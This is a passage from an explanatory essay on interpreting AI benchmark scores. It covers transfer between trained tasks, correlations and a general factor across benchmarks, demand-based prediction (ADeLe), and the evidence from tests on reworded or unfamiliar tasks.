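where G is now only the general improvement that would have happened without the targeting. With the same variances, b is 0.31 when λ is 0, and 0.62 when λ is one half. If all of the targeted gain is general, b is 0.92. A negative λ means that the training damages other abilities.

### Does training for some tasks improve others?

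Models with similar mathematics scores can perform very differently on other tasks. Huan and colleagues compared two copies of Qwen3-14B after further training only on mathematics. One learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning. They averaged 49.8% and 53.8% on four mathematics tests, up from 27.7% before this training. On four tests that require little reasoning, such as following instructions, the original model averaged 45.7%. The copy that imitated solutions fell to 21.1%, while the other rose to 53.2%.

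The same researchers tested more than 20 published models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not improve elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than those trained by imitation. But when Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, both got better at mathematics, while on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

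Cheng and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mainly changes which methods a model prefers. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions and sorted them by method. The Qwen model used an average of 3.24 methods per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. On one programming question, it had used three methods, but after training it always used binary search, a quick way to find an item in an ordered list. A stronger preference for a method will help on other tasks where the method works and hurt where it doesn't. The training may do more than narrow the choice, since 12.7% of the later answers used a method that hadn't appeared in the 16 earlier answers to that question.

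If methods carry over, a change of topic should matter less than a change of method. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, using problems that paired different topics and methods. For example, they could prepare a model for a probability problem solved by counting something in two ways by training it either on other probability problems or on combinatorics problems solved the same way. Training on the same method worked better than training on the same topic in all 40 comparisons.

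A model's earlier training also seems to matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, probably because the model's earlier training had already covered these three extensively. Performance on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on those tasks directly.

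Transfer looks weaker for agents that have to take many steps. Xi and colleagues trained two small models in one of five environments at a time and then tested them in all five. On average, the smaller model gained about 51 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.32 points in the others. The larger model gained about 41 and 3.44 points. Practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's score in a simulated shop by 18 points, because both tasks reward good searches. Practice in BabyAI, a simple grid world, lowered its shop score from 28.6 to 10.3, apparently because the model had come to depend on the list of permitted actions that BabyAI provides at every step.

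Liu and colleagues found more losses than gains. Training a model on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, raised its success there by 47.2 points but cut its success in the simulated shop from 34.4% to 15.2%. Part of that drop may have happened because the model had only recently learned to use the shop. The original model could hardly use it, so the researchers gave it 20 rounds of practice there before training it on ALFWorld. But training in the shop also cut success on ALFWorld, which the model had not just learned, from 25.8% to 10.8%.

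Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant details to the ALFWorld descriptions, so that the model had to pick out what mattered. After this training, it scored 23.8% in the shop instead of 15.2%, with no loss on ALFWorld. So λ depends on how developers train as well as on what they train for.

The results of Xi and colleagues suggest that a point gained in one environment comes with roughly 0.07 or 0.08 points in the others. Using that as λ in the formula raises the estimate of general improvement only from 0.31 to about 0.35 points. This is a rough guide, since points in different environments aren't equivalent. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than the leading ones, and most were trained on one subject or environment at a time.

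### Training on enough kinds of task

Large companies can train a model on hundreds of kinds of task at once, and their defenders can argue that this is how to produce broad ability. A model trained on only a few kinds of task can succeed by learning the quirks of each one, but with enough kinds it may be easier to learn skills they share, such as planning, checking work and recovering from mistakes. GPT-3 offers some support for this, since it became useful for many tasks after being trained only to predict text.

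Recent experiments offer more direct support, though on a small scale. *LatentGym* (2026) trains agents on series of related games, in which an agent can use what it learned in earlier rounds. The researchers trained a model on three of four environments and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each environment in turn. The trained model always beat the original, by 14% on average. In *CrossEnv* (2026), agents practised on synthetic tasks that required up to 14 actions with software tools. Two of the three models also improved on tasks that required 24 to 28 actions, while the smallest got worse at these late in its training. The researchers also tested two models on outside benchmarks, and both improved, on average, even on the tasks least like their training.

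These results make it unreasonable to assume that λ is always close to zero. But the argument depends on how quickly λ grows as developers add more kinds of task, which the results don't show. A company could test this by leaving several kinds of task out of training entirely and comparing models trained on 10, 50 and 200 other kinds. If performance on the omitted kinds kept rising, training for many benchmarks would be a route to general ability.

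Even if it didn't, the model might still meet some definitions of general intelligence. A company could in principle meet OpenAI's economic definition by training a model for one job after another. That would count for little under Chollet's definition, because the model would still be slow to learn a new job. The dispute is therefore about what people mean by "general" as well as about the facts.

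### Questions to ask of an announcement

The correction depends first on who chose the test. If the developer did, the reader should ask how many benchmarks and versions of the model it tried, and subtract the corresponding bias in the table above. If the developer won't give a number, it is safer to assume ten than one. If an outside group published its list of benchmarks in advance and reports every result, the score needs no correction for selection.

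The timing of the choice also matters. A developer can train for a test it knows about before training ends, or pick a flattering test if it chooses after seeing the scores. The best time to choose is after the developer has finished the model but before anyone has seen its results. For a new benchmark, readers should also ask which systems the makers used to reject easy tasks, since those systems will start with artificially low scores.

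The hardest question is what the developer trained for. OpenAI partly answered it for GPT-6 Astra by mentioning training for professional environments. Astra scored about 23 points higher than its predecessor on the professional tasks in AutomationBench. With the invented variances used above, a reader who had expected no rise would attribute about 7 of those points to general improvement if the training targeted such work, and 19 if it did not. Someone who thinks office tasks teach widely useful skills would choose a figure in between.

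Most announcements give less information than that. If an announcement doesn't describe the training, the developer may or may not have targeted the test. Readers who assume the developer didn't will overestimate general progress whenever a benchmark is famous enough to be worth winning.

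## What one score predicts about other scores

Even if an announcement omits how a developer trained a model, readers can look at how other models with similar scores did on other benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, a single score is some evidence about tasks outside that benchmark. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in human test results for more than a century, and researchers now apply their methods to language models.

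### Correlations, factors and components

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even quite different ones. He suggested that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, influenced scores on all of these tests. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between mental tests like those Spearman studied at about 0.45 to 0.50.

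Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could have produced the correlations. With only one factor, a model's score on benchmark *j* is

$$z_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

Here z is the score, in standard deviations above or below the average model, and f is the model's position on the factor. The loading λ is how strongly the benchmark is linked to the factor, and ε is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. If the equation is right, the correlation between any two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. For example, three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst estimates the loadings from the observed correlations, and adds a second factor if one can't reproduce the correlations well enough.

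Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. In this invented example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, or 65% on average. Researchers call a factor general when it alone accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

Principal component analysis is a simpler method related to factor analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first. Components include all the variation in the scores, even the part specific to one benchmark, which factor analysis tries to set aside. With either method, researchers name each dimension themselves, based on which tests have high loadings on it.

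### The general factor in language models' scores

Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face in March 2024 and cut the list to 591 by removing near-copies. All the correlations between the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, much higher than in people. The choice of tests may explain some of that high average. No test involved shapes or space, and three composite tests of general knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were practically the same test. Long tests also contain less random error, which raises correlations, and the average among the six shortest tests was 0.63.

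In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors rather than one in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. They named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning, and concluded that models' capabilities "are not monolithic". But they had only about as many models as tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. The factors also correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a more general factor could still underlie them.

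*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in 156 models' results on ten common benchmarks. It treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. A model's index score predicts its scores on the individual benchmarks well.

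Kearns analysed the largest sample, 4,395 openly available models, on 19 kinds of puzzle from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. The most recent study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used a leaderboard that the testing company Artificial Analysis published in July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each of which is a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks that Zhu chose. Four of those benchmarks, including GDPval, are economic, meaning that they imitate paid or practical work. The other eight cover subjects such as science, coding and following instructions.

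| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% of all variation |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33%, then 31% and 17% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Not given | 75% of all variation |
| Epoch AI | Not given | Up to 39 | Not given | About half of all variation |
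| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of shared variation |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 0.79 | 79% of all variation |

The figures in the last column come from different methods, so small differences between them mean nothing. Zhu also reports that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of the shared variation when the analysis is required to find three factors.

The general factor might be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the first group had eight models and the second had four, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a change. Zhu's much larger sample suggests that one dimension still dominated in 2026.

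All these results depend on the choice of models and tests. The ADeLe Team, which has a rival method, points out that factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. The general factor therefore can't reveal an ability that every model has or that every model lacks, which matters a great deal for claims about general intelligence. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. If all its rivals had also scored zero, the general factor would not reflect that gap.

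### What a correlation of 0.79 predicts

Zhu's average of 0.79 is a correlation between rankings, but treating it as an ordinary correlation gives a useful rule of thumb. If both sets of scores are in standard deviations from the average, the best straight-line prediction of one from the other, and the typical error of that prediction, are

$$\hat{z}_2 = r z_1, \qquad \text{spread} = \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

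With a correlation of 0.79, a model that is 2 standard deviations above average on one benchmark is expected to be 0.79 × 2 = 1.58 standard deviations above average on another, with a typical error of 0.61. If the errors follow a normal curve, the model's second score will almost certainly be above average, but it has only about a one in four chance of being 2 or more standard deviations above.

If the average model scores 50% on the second benchmark and the standard deviation is 15 points, the prediction is about 74%, give or take 9 points, and a score anywhere from 56% to 92% would be unsurprising. That is much better than guessing 50%, but too imprecise for anyone deciding whether to trust the model with a particular job.

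Scores on several benchmarks together predict another score better than one does. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks has a correlation of 0.79, the average of eleven should account for 77% of the variation in the twelfth, compared with 62% for a single benchmark. Zhu also measured 77% for the economic benchmarks, using a simple average of the other eleven.

Psychologists call the share of a total score that reflects what its parts have in common its reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula gives it for *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*:

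$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r} = \frac{12 \times 0.79}{1 + 11 \times 0.79} \approx 0.98$$

So twelve such benchmarks together measure their common factor almost perfectly. A score on one benchmark gives a model's position on that factor to within about 0.46 standard deviations, and scores on all twelve give it to within about 0.15.

High reliability does not show that the common factor is general intelligence. Twelve benchmarks could agree because they all reward broad reasoning, because they all reward knowledge from the same websites, or because the same companies work hard on all of them. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac call their factor artificial general ability instead of intelligence. They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning the skills a system has picked up from its training.

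These correlations also affect how to read the long tables of benchmark results that come with new models. According to Epoch AI, Google's announcement of Gemini 3 showed the model leading on nineteen benchmarks. With correlations this high, a model that leads on the first few is likely to do well on most of the rest, so nineteen leads are weaker evidence than they would be if the results were independent. The later rows mainly make the estimate of the same factor more precise.

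### How much of the factor is size or date

Part of the correlation arises because the samples mix strong and weak models. A small model from 2023 does worse than a large one from 2026 at nearly everything, so including both kinds raises all the correlations.

Kearns found that the dominant factor rose with a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). After Kearns subtracted what size alone would predict, the average correlation between puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size and that including size in the analysis shows the factor "to be illusory".

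That goes too far. A correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the one in people. Kearns's preferred analysis replaced the dominant factor with three smaller ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, but it also rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings. An analysis that rescaled the scores but left out size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling probably broke up the factor. An ability linked to size can still be real, just as strength is real even though it is linked to muscle mass.

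Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models now, so Zhu used release dates instead. The date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor (an R² of 0.505). Zhu then subtracted the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, which cut the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, gives a 24-point fall.

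The trend over time reflects real improvement in newer models, but it makes the correlation of 0.79 too high for comparing models of the same age. If release date explains half of the common factor and has no other effect on the scores, the correlation falls to about 0.65 among models released together. A model 2 standard deviations ahead of its contemporaries on one benchmark should then be about 1.3 ahead on another, with a standard deviation of 0.76 around that estimate. This is a rough calculation, but a buyer choosing between this month's models should expect one score to predict another less well than the 0.79 figure suggests.

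### Two tests that disagree

Zhu's main question was whether economic benchmarks measure anything that the others miss, and two standard ways of answering it gave different results.

The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Zhu decided in advance to keep a factor only if it accounted for more variation than random numbers usually would in a table of the same size. In the original scores, the first factor accounted for 9.53 benchmarks' worth of variation out of twelve. The second accounted for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random numbers could produce. Only one factor passed, both before and after the adjustment for dates, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

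In the predictive test, Zhu held back one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its margin of error excludes zero, so the scores have more than one useful dimension.

Both answers can be right, because a second dimension may be too faint to distinguish from noise among 96 configurations and still improve a forecast slightly. Zhu's result holds for the linear methods, which predicted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. Because the other three economic benchmarks were among the eleven, the test can't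 show whether academic scores alone would have been enough.

An overall index captures most of what separates models, and the pattern of strengths and weaknesses adds a little more. A factor that explains 77% of the variation still leaves 23% unexplained, which is more than enough for models' abilities to be jagged, with surprising failures next to impressive successes. The ADeLe Team, however, thinks it is inconsistent to hold both that models have only one to three abilities and that their abilities are jagged.

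### One deep ability or many paid-for ones

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all the abilities at once and the scores rise together.

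The two explanations predict nearly the same table of scores but differ greatly in what one score implies about other tasks. If the ability is deep, a record score in mathematics suggests that the model will also do well in law, medicine and tasks that nobody has thought of yet. If the pattern is contingent, the same record is evidence about law only because a company that can afford to train for mathematics probably trains for law too, and it is hardly any evidence about tasks that no developer has worked on. Progress could still be broad, but developers would have to fund work on each new kind of task.

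Psychologists have had a version of this argument since 1916, as Krakauer recounts. Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can be correlated without a single common cause if each test draws on many small processes and the tests share some of them. Language models can also resemble one another for reasons that don't apply to people, including training on much of the same internet text and having developers who aim at the same known benchmarks.

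Epoch AI's second component provides a small piece of evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at tasks that require a series of actions on a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and, as the contingent explanation predicts, its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

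The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI says, because the component barely stood out from noise. The pattern has also changed. By 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which fits either explanation, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics or the whole model may have improved.

Burnell and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). If a single ability determined both scores, they should have moved in the same direction. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only 29 models and they also differed in other ways.

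Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general index. The deep explanation predicts that they will, even if no company has worked on anything similar, while the contingent explanation predicts a weak relationship. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the contingent explanation look better supported than it is. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing the subject in advance and publishing whatever they find. They would also need a test of moderate difficulty, since scores that are all near zero or all near 100% vary too little to show a correlation.

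A more direct test is to train a model on one kind of task and see whether its other abilities rise in step, which would favour the deep explanation. The training experiments with small models mostly found partial or patchy transfer, which fits neither extreme, and the history doesn't either. GPT-3 could translate and answer trivia questions without special training for either, which is hard to explain if every ability needs separate work. But if developers could only raise all abilities together, Claude's profile would be hard to explain. The truth probably lies between the two, and how well a score predicts performance on a new task will depend on how much that task shares with work developers have already done.

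### Why the correlation can fail for one system

A correlation found in one group of systems supports a prediction about a new system only if that system resembles the group. The models in these studies are nearly all general-purpose language models, so the correlations don't support predictions about a system built for one test.

Scores on different tests usually rise together, but targeted training can raise one score without the cause that usually raises the others. Ilić and Gignac discuss the example of IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued at the time that Watson would probably do badly on reasoning tasks, because IBM had designed it to answer Jeopardy! questions. He proposed giving such machines a new set of intelligence tests, written by experts, without letting the engineers add data or methods afterwards.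 The tiny models that do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles are a more recent example of targeted training.

A correlation can stay high even when predictions based on it are far off for one model. Suppose 99 ordinary models have a correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks, and someone adds a specialist that is 2 standard deviations above average on the first and average on the second. The correlation across all 100 falls only to about 0.77, but the formula would have put the specialist 1.58 standard deviations above average on the second benchmark. A reader should therefore find out what kind of system they are looking at before using the correlation. For a general-purpose model from a large developer, 0.65 to 0.79 is a reasonable starting point. For a system designed around the test, it is safer to assume a correlation near zero until there is a second result.

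### Predicting from the demands of a task

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced another approach, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which uses the same scales to describe what each question requires and what a single model can do, without comparing models.

Eleven of the 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the task is and how long it would take a person. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and goes up to 5 or more. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other people's minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

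Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, giving it written descriptions and examples for each level. On a sample that five people also rated, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings those people agreed on.

They then ran 15 models on the questions. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the questions in which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge, and plotted the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3. The model got 62% of these questions right. Adding enough copies of the hardest ones would lower its score below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change.

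In a simplified example from the paper, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this shortfall, which an average of the four abilities would hide.

The time scale also addresses another problem, which is that a score on multi-step questions can understate a model's skill at each step. Suppose a model gets simple sums right 95% of the time. If a question contains ten of them and requires all ten answers to be correct, the model will pass only about 60% of the time, even though the individual sums are no harder.

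Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate, from a question's demands, the model's chance of answering correctly. They judged these programs by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On new questions from familiar tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 across the 15 models, according to the ADeLe Team. On tasks left out of the programs' training, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.88 to 0.85. On these unfamiliar tasks, the programs made better forecasts than ones that read the question's text directly.

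Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that its method predicts the performance of models such as GPT-4o with about 88% accuracy, and mentions unfamiliar tasks in the same passage. But the figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which measures how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, not the share of forecasts that were right.

The demand ratings also help explain why a model can get very different scores on tests with the same label. According to Microsoft, one model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the second demands far more. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of all claimed or measured abilities that were both claimed and measured. The highest share was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench, and nine benchmarks got zero. This standard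 is strict, since a benchmark can fail it by having too few easy or hard questions, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a benchmark's name.

ADeLe has limits too. The 15 models are now old, the first version covers only text, and every profile omits any ability outside the 18 scales chosen in advance. The method also needs a model's results on many questions of known difficulty, which a single published percentage doesn't provide. Someone with only that percentage can still rate the benchmark's questions and compare them with the task they care about. The score is a fair guide if the new task makes similar demands at similar levels, but even a perfect score can't predict the result if the task demands much more of something the benchmark barely tested.

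## What tests on unfamiliar tasks can establish

Researchers can also test a system on tasks that differ from its training. The less a task resembles anything the system has practised, the harder it is to attribute success to practice. Tests called unfamiliar range from old questions with new names in them to games whose rules the system isn't told, so what a pass shows depends heavily on the test.

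### Chollet's scale

Chollet arranges generalisation on a scale. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every position doesn't generalise at all, because no position can be new to it. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known range of tasks, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a household robot that can make a cup of coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet thought only humans and possibly some other intelligent species could do this.

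A task can be new to a system but not to the people who built it. If a programmer studies a type of puzzle and writes rules for solving it, the programmer has done most of the generalising. Chollet separates system-centric generalisation, where the situation is new only to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it is also new to the developers. GLUE does not test developer-aware generalisation, because developers knew its tasks in advance. New levels of a video game test only local generalisation, because they are new examples of the same task.

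The main kinds of test fit roughly onto this scale.

| Kind of test | How researchers build it | What a pass makes unlikely | What a pass leaves open | Highest level it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | Change the names, numbers or phrasing of old questions | Memory of the exact text | Skill at this one kind of question | Local |
| Longer or harder combinations | Add steps, or join familiar parts in new ways | A fixed recipe for questions of one length | Practice with every part | Between local and broad |
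| Tasks from after the training cut-off | Write or collect tasks once training has ended | Memory of the tasks and answers | Practice on close relatives | Local, or broad if the kind of task is new |
| New domains | Move to a subject, place or source of data outside the training | Reliance on details of the old domain | Undisclosed training in the new domain | Broad |
| Environments with unknown rules | Let the system discover the rules by acting | Knowledge of the rules in advance | Practice at exploring similar environments | Extreme, if developers had met nothing similar |

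### Old questions with new details

Small changes to a question can lower a language model's accuracy by many percentage points. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that accuracy on a sentence-completion task fell from 98% to 71% after researchers rephrased the templates. Adding a distractor to MMLU questions lowered accuracy from 65% to 55%, and changing the symbols that label the answer options lowered it from 65% to 60%.

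*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 22 scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's score fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%, while that of Google's small Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%.

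They also made the problems longer. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that gets cheaper after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a clause with another price cut after 25 minutes, and the hardest adds a second clause with a discount on bills over $10. Gemma2-9b-it scored 68.1% on problems with one extra clause and 41.8% on problems with two. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 95.4% and 94.0%.

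Some decline is normal, since longer problems offer more chances for error. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, which they take as a sign of pattern-matching. Gemma2-9b-it lost a larger share of its score with the second added clause than with the first. But the second clause also introduced a percentage discount, a new kind of step, and the researchers say that one clause may not equal one step. They also trained another small model on 10,000 problems with one extra clause. It got slightly better at those problems but worse at problems with two extra clauses, which is better evidence of limited generalisation.

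Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding an irrelevant remark to each maths problem. One problem about picking kiwis mentions that five of them "were a bit smaller than average", and two models subtracted those five from the total. On the altered problems, GPT-4o scored 63.1%, o1-preview 77.4% and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini 18.0%. Phi-3-mini had scored 85.0% on the originals. The researchers hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

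Critics soon questioned the paper's statistics. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, used the paper as a case study in how to compare models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although luck affects a score on so few problems by several points. They accept that the drops from new names and numbers are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions.

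Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some problems being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change. They also found that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges close. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8 models. A change that isn't significant can still be real, and 22 drops among 25 models seem unlikely to be chance. But all the models faced the same 100 originals, so one accidental difference between those and the new problems, such as the size of the numbers, could have lowered nearly every model's score on the new ones.

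Some of the supposedly irrelevant remarks may have been relevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple never released its problems with added remarks, so Claude wrote 945 new ones, and the models' scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of the problems. One rejected remark mentioned that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which might make a careful reader wonder which price to use. On the remaining 117 problems, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

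This explains much of the original drop but perhaps not all of it. With 117 problems, a true drop of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed. Claude kept 36% of the remarks and GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the same set, so "irrelevant" is partly a matter of opinion. Some of the original mistakes also look like plain errors. In one problem, o1-preview had to work out what a customer should pay "now" for school supplies. The problem included the prices and a remark that they had been 10% lower last year, and o1-preview took 10% off. Giving the same problems to people would be the best way to separate trick questions from poor reasoning.

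GSM-Symbolic is fair evidence that some small models of 2024 were fragile, but weak evidence about what language models in general can do. A model's success on the test today is also weak evidence of general intelligence, because the test covers only school mathematics.

### New tasks of an old kind

A model cannot have memorised a task written after its training ended. Each year's new olympiad problems meet that condition, but they may still be familiar, because models can practise on decades of earlier problems and the same methods may work on the new ones. Solving open research problems, as OpenAI's models did in 2026, is stronger evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks.

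The stated cut-off can also be misleading, because developers may train a model on some data from after that date. The safest tasks are those written after the model's release.

### When familiar and unfamiliar scores rise together

Ordinary benchmarks would be better evidence of generalisation than their critics allow if models that scored better on familiar data also reliably scored better on unfamiliar data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in more than 3,000 image-processing models. They tested each model on data similar to its training data and on data that differed from it, such as satellite pictures from later years or wildlife-camera photographs from new places.

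Most models fell close to a line of this form:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the standard normal curve, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The constants a and b depend on the pair of datasets. In a hypothetical example with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets 78% on the new data, and one with 95% gets 87%. Both models do worse on the new data, but the better one widens its lead, as happened with the new ImageNet photographs.

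The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on those photographs and 98.4% among 162 models on the satellite pictures. The fit was looser for the wildlife camera images, at 88.1% for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 53.6% for those that hadn't.

Models' accuracy on slides of breast tissue from familiar hospitals did not reliably predict their accuracy on slides from a new one. Models that scored 95% on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Adding random noise to ordinary pictures also disrupted the relationship between familiar and unfamiliar scores. In both cases the task stayed the same and the images changed only slightly, so a change that looks small to a person can make a familiar score useless for predicting performance.

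Accuracy on unfamiliar data can even fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which a model had to lose some accuracy on familiar data to do well on shifted data. For example, a network might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them. Relying more on grass would help with ordinary farm photographs but hurt with photographs of cows on a beach. A developer who always keeps the version with the best score on familiar data would discard the version that handles beaches best.

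Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages can hide groups of related examples on which models with higher familiar scores do worse. They searched the unfamiliar data for such groups. According to a summary on Papernotes, these made up as much as 75% of the data, and the correlation between familiar and unfamiliar scores was as low as −0.92. Searching for failures will exaggerate how typical they are, but groups that large are hard to dismiss as flukes.

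*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests of generalisation leave out the changes that would lower the score of a model that uses shortcuts. Rising scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence of whether a model uses them.

A model's confidence can be as unreliable a guide as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks a model's perplexity during training, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct output. Perplexity and errors fell together on familiar data, but on shifted data the most accurate version had some of the highest perplexity, apparently because it had become overconfident in its wrong answers.

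### Languages that nobody speaks

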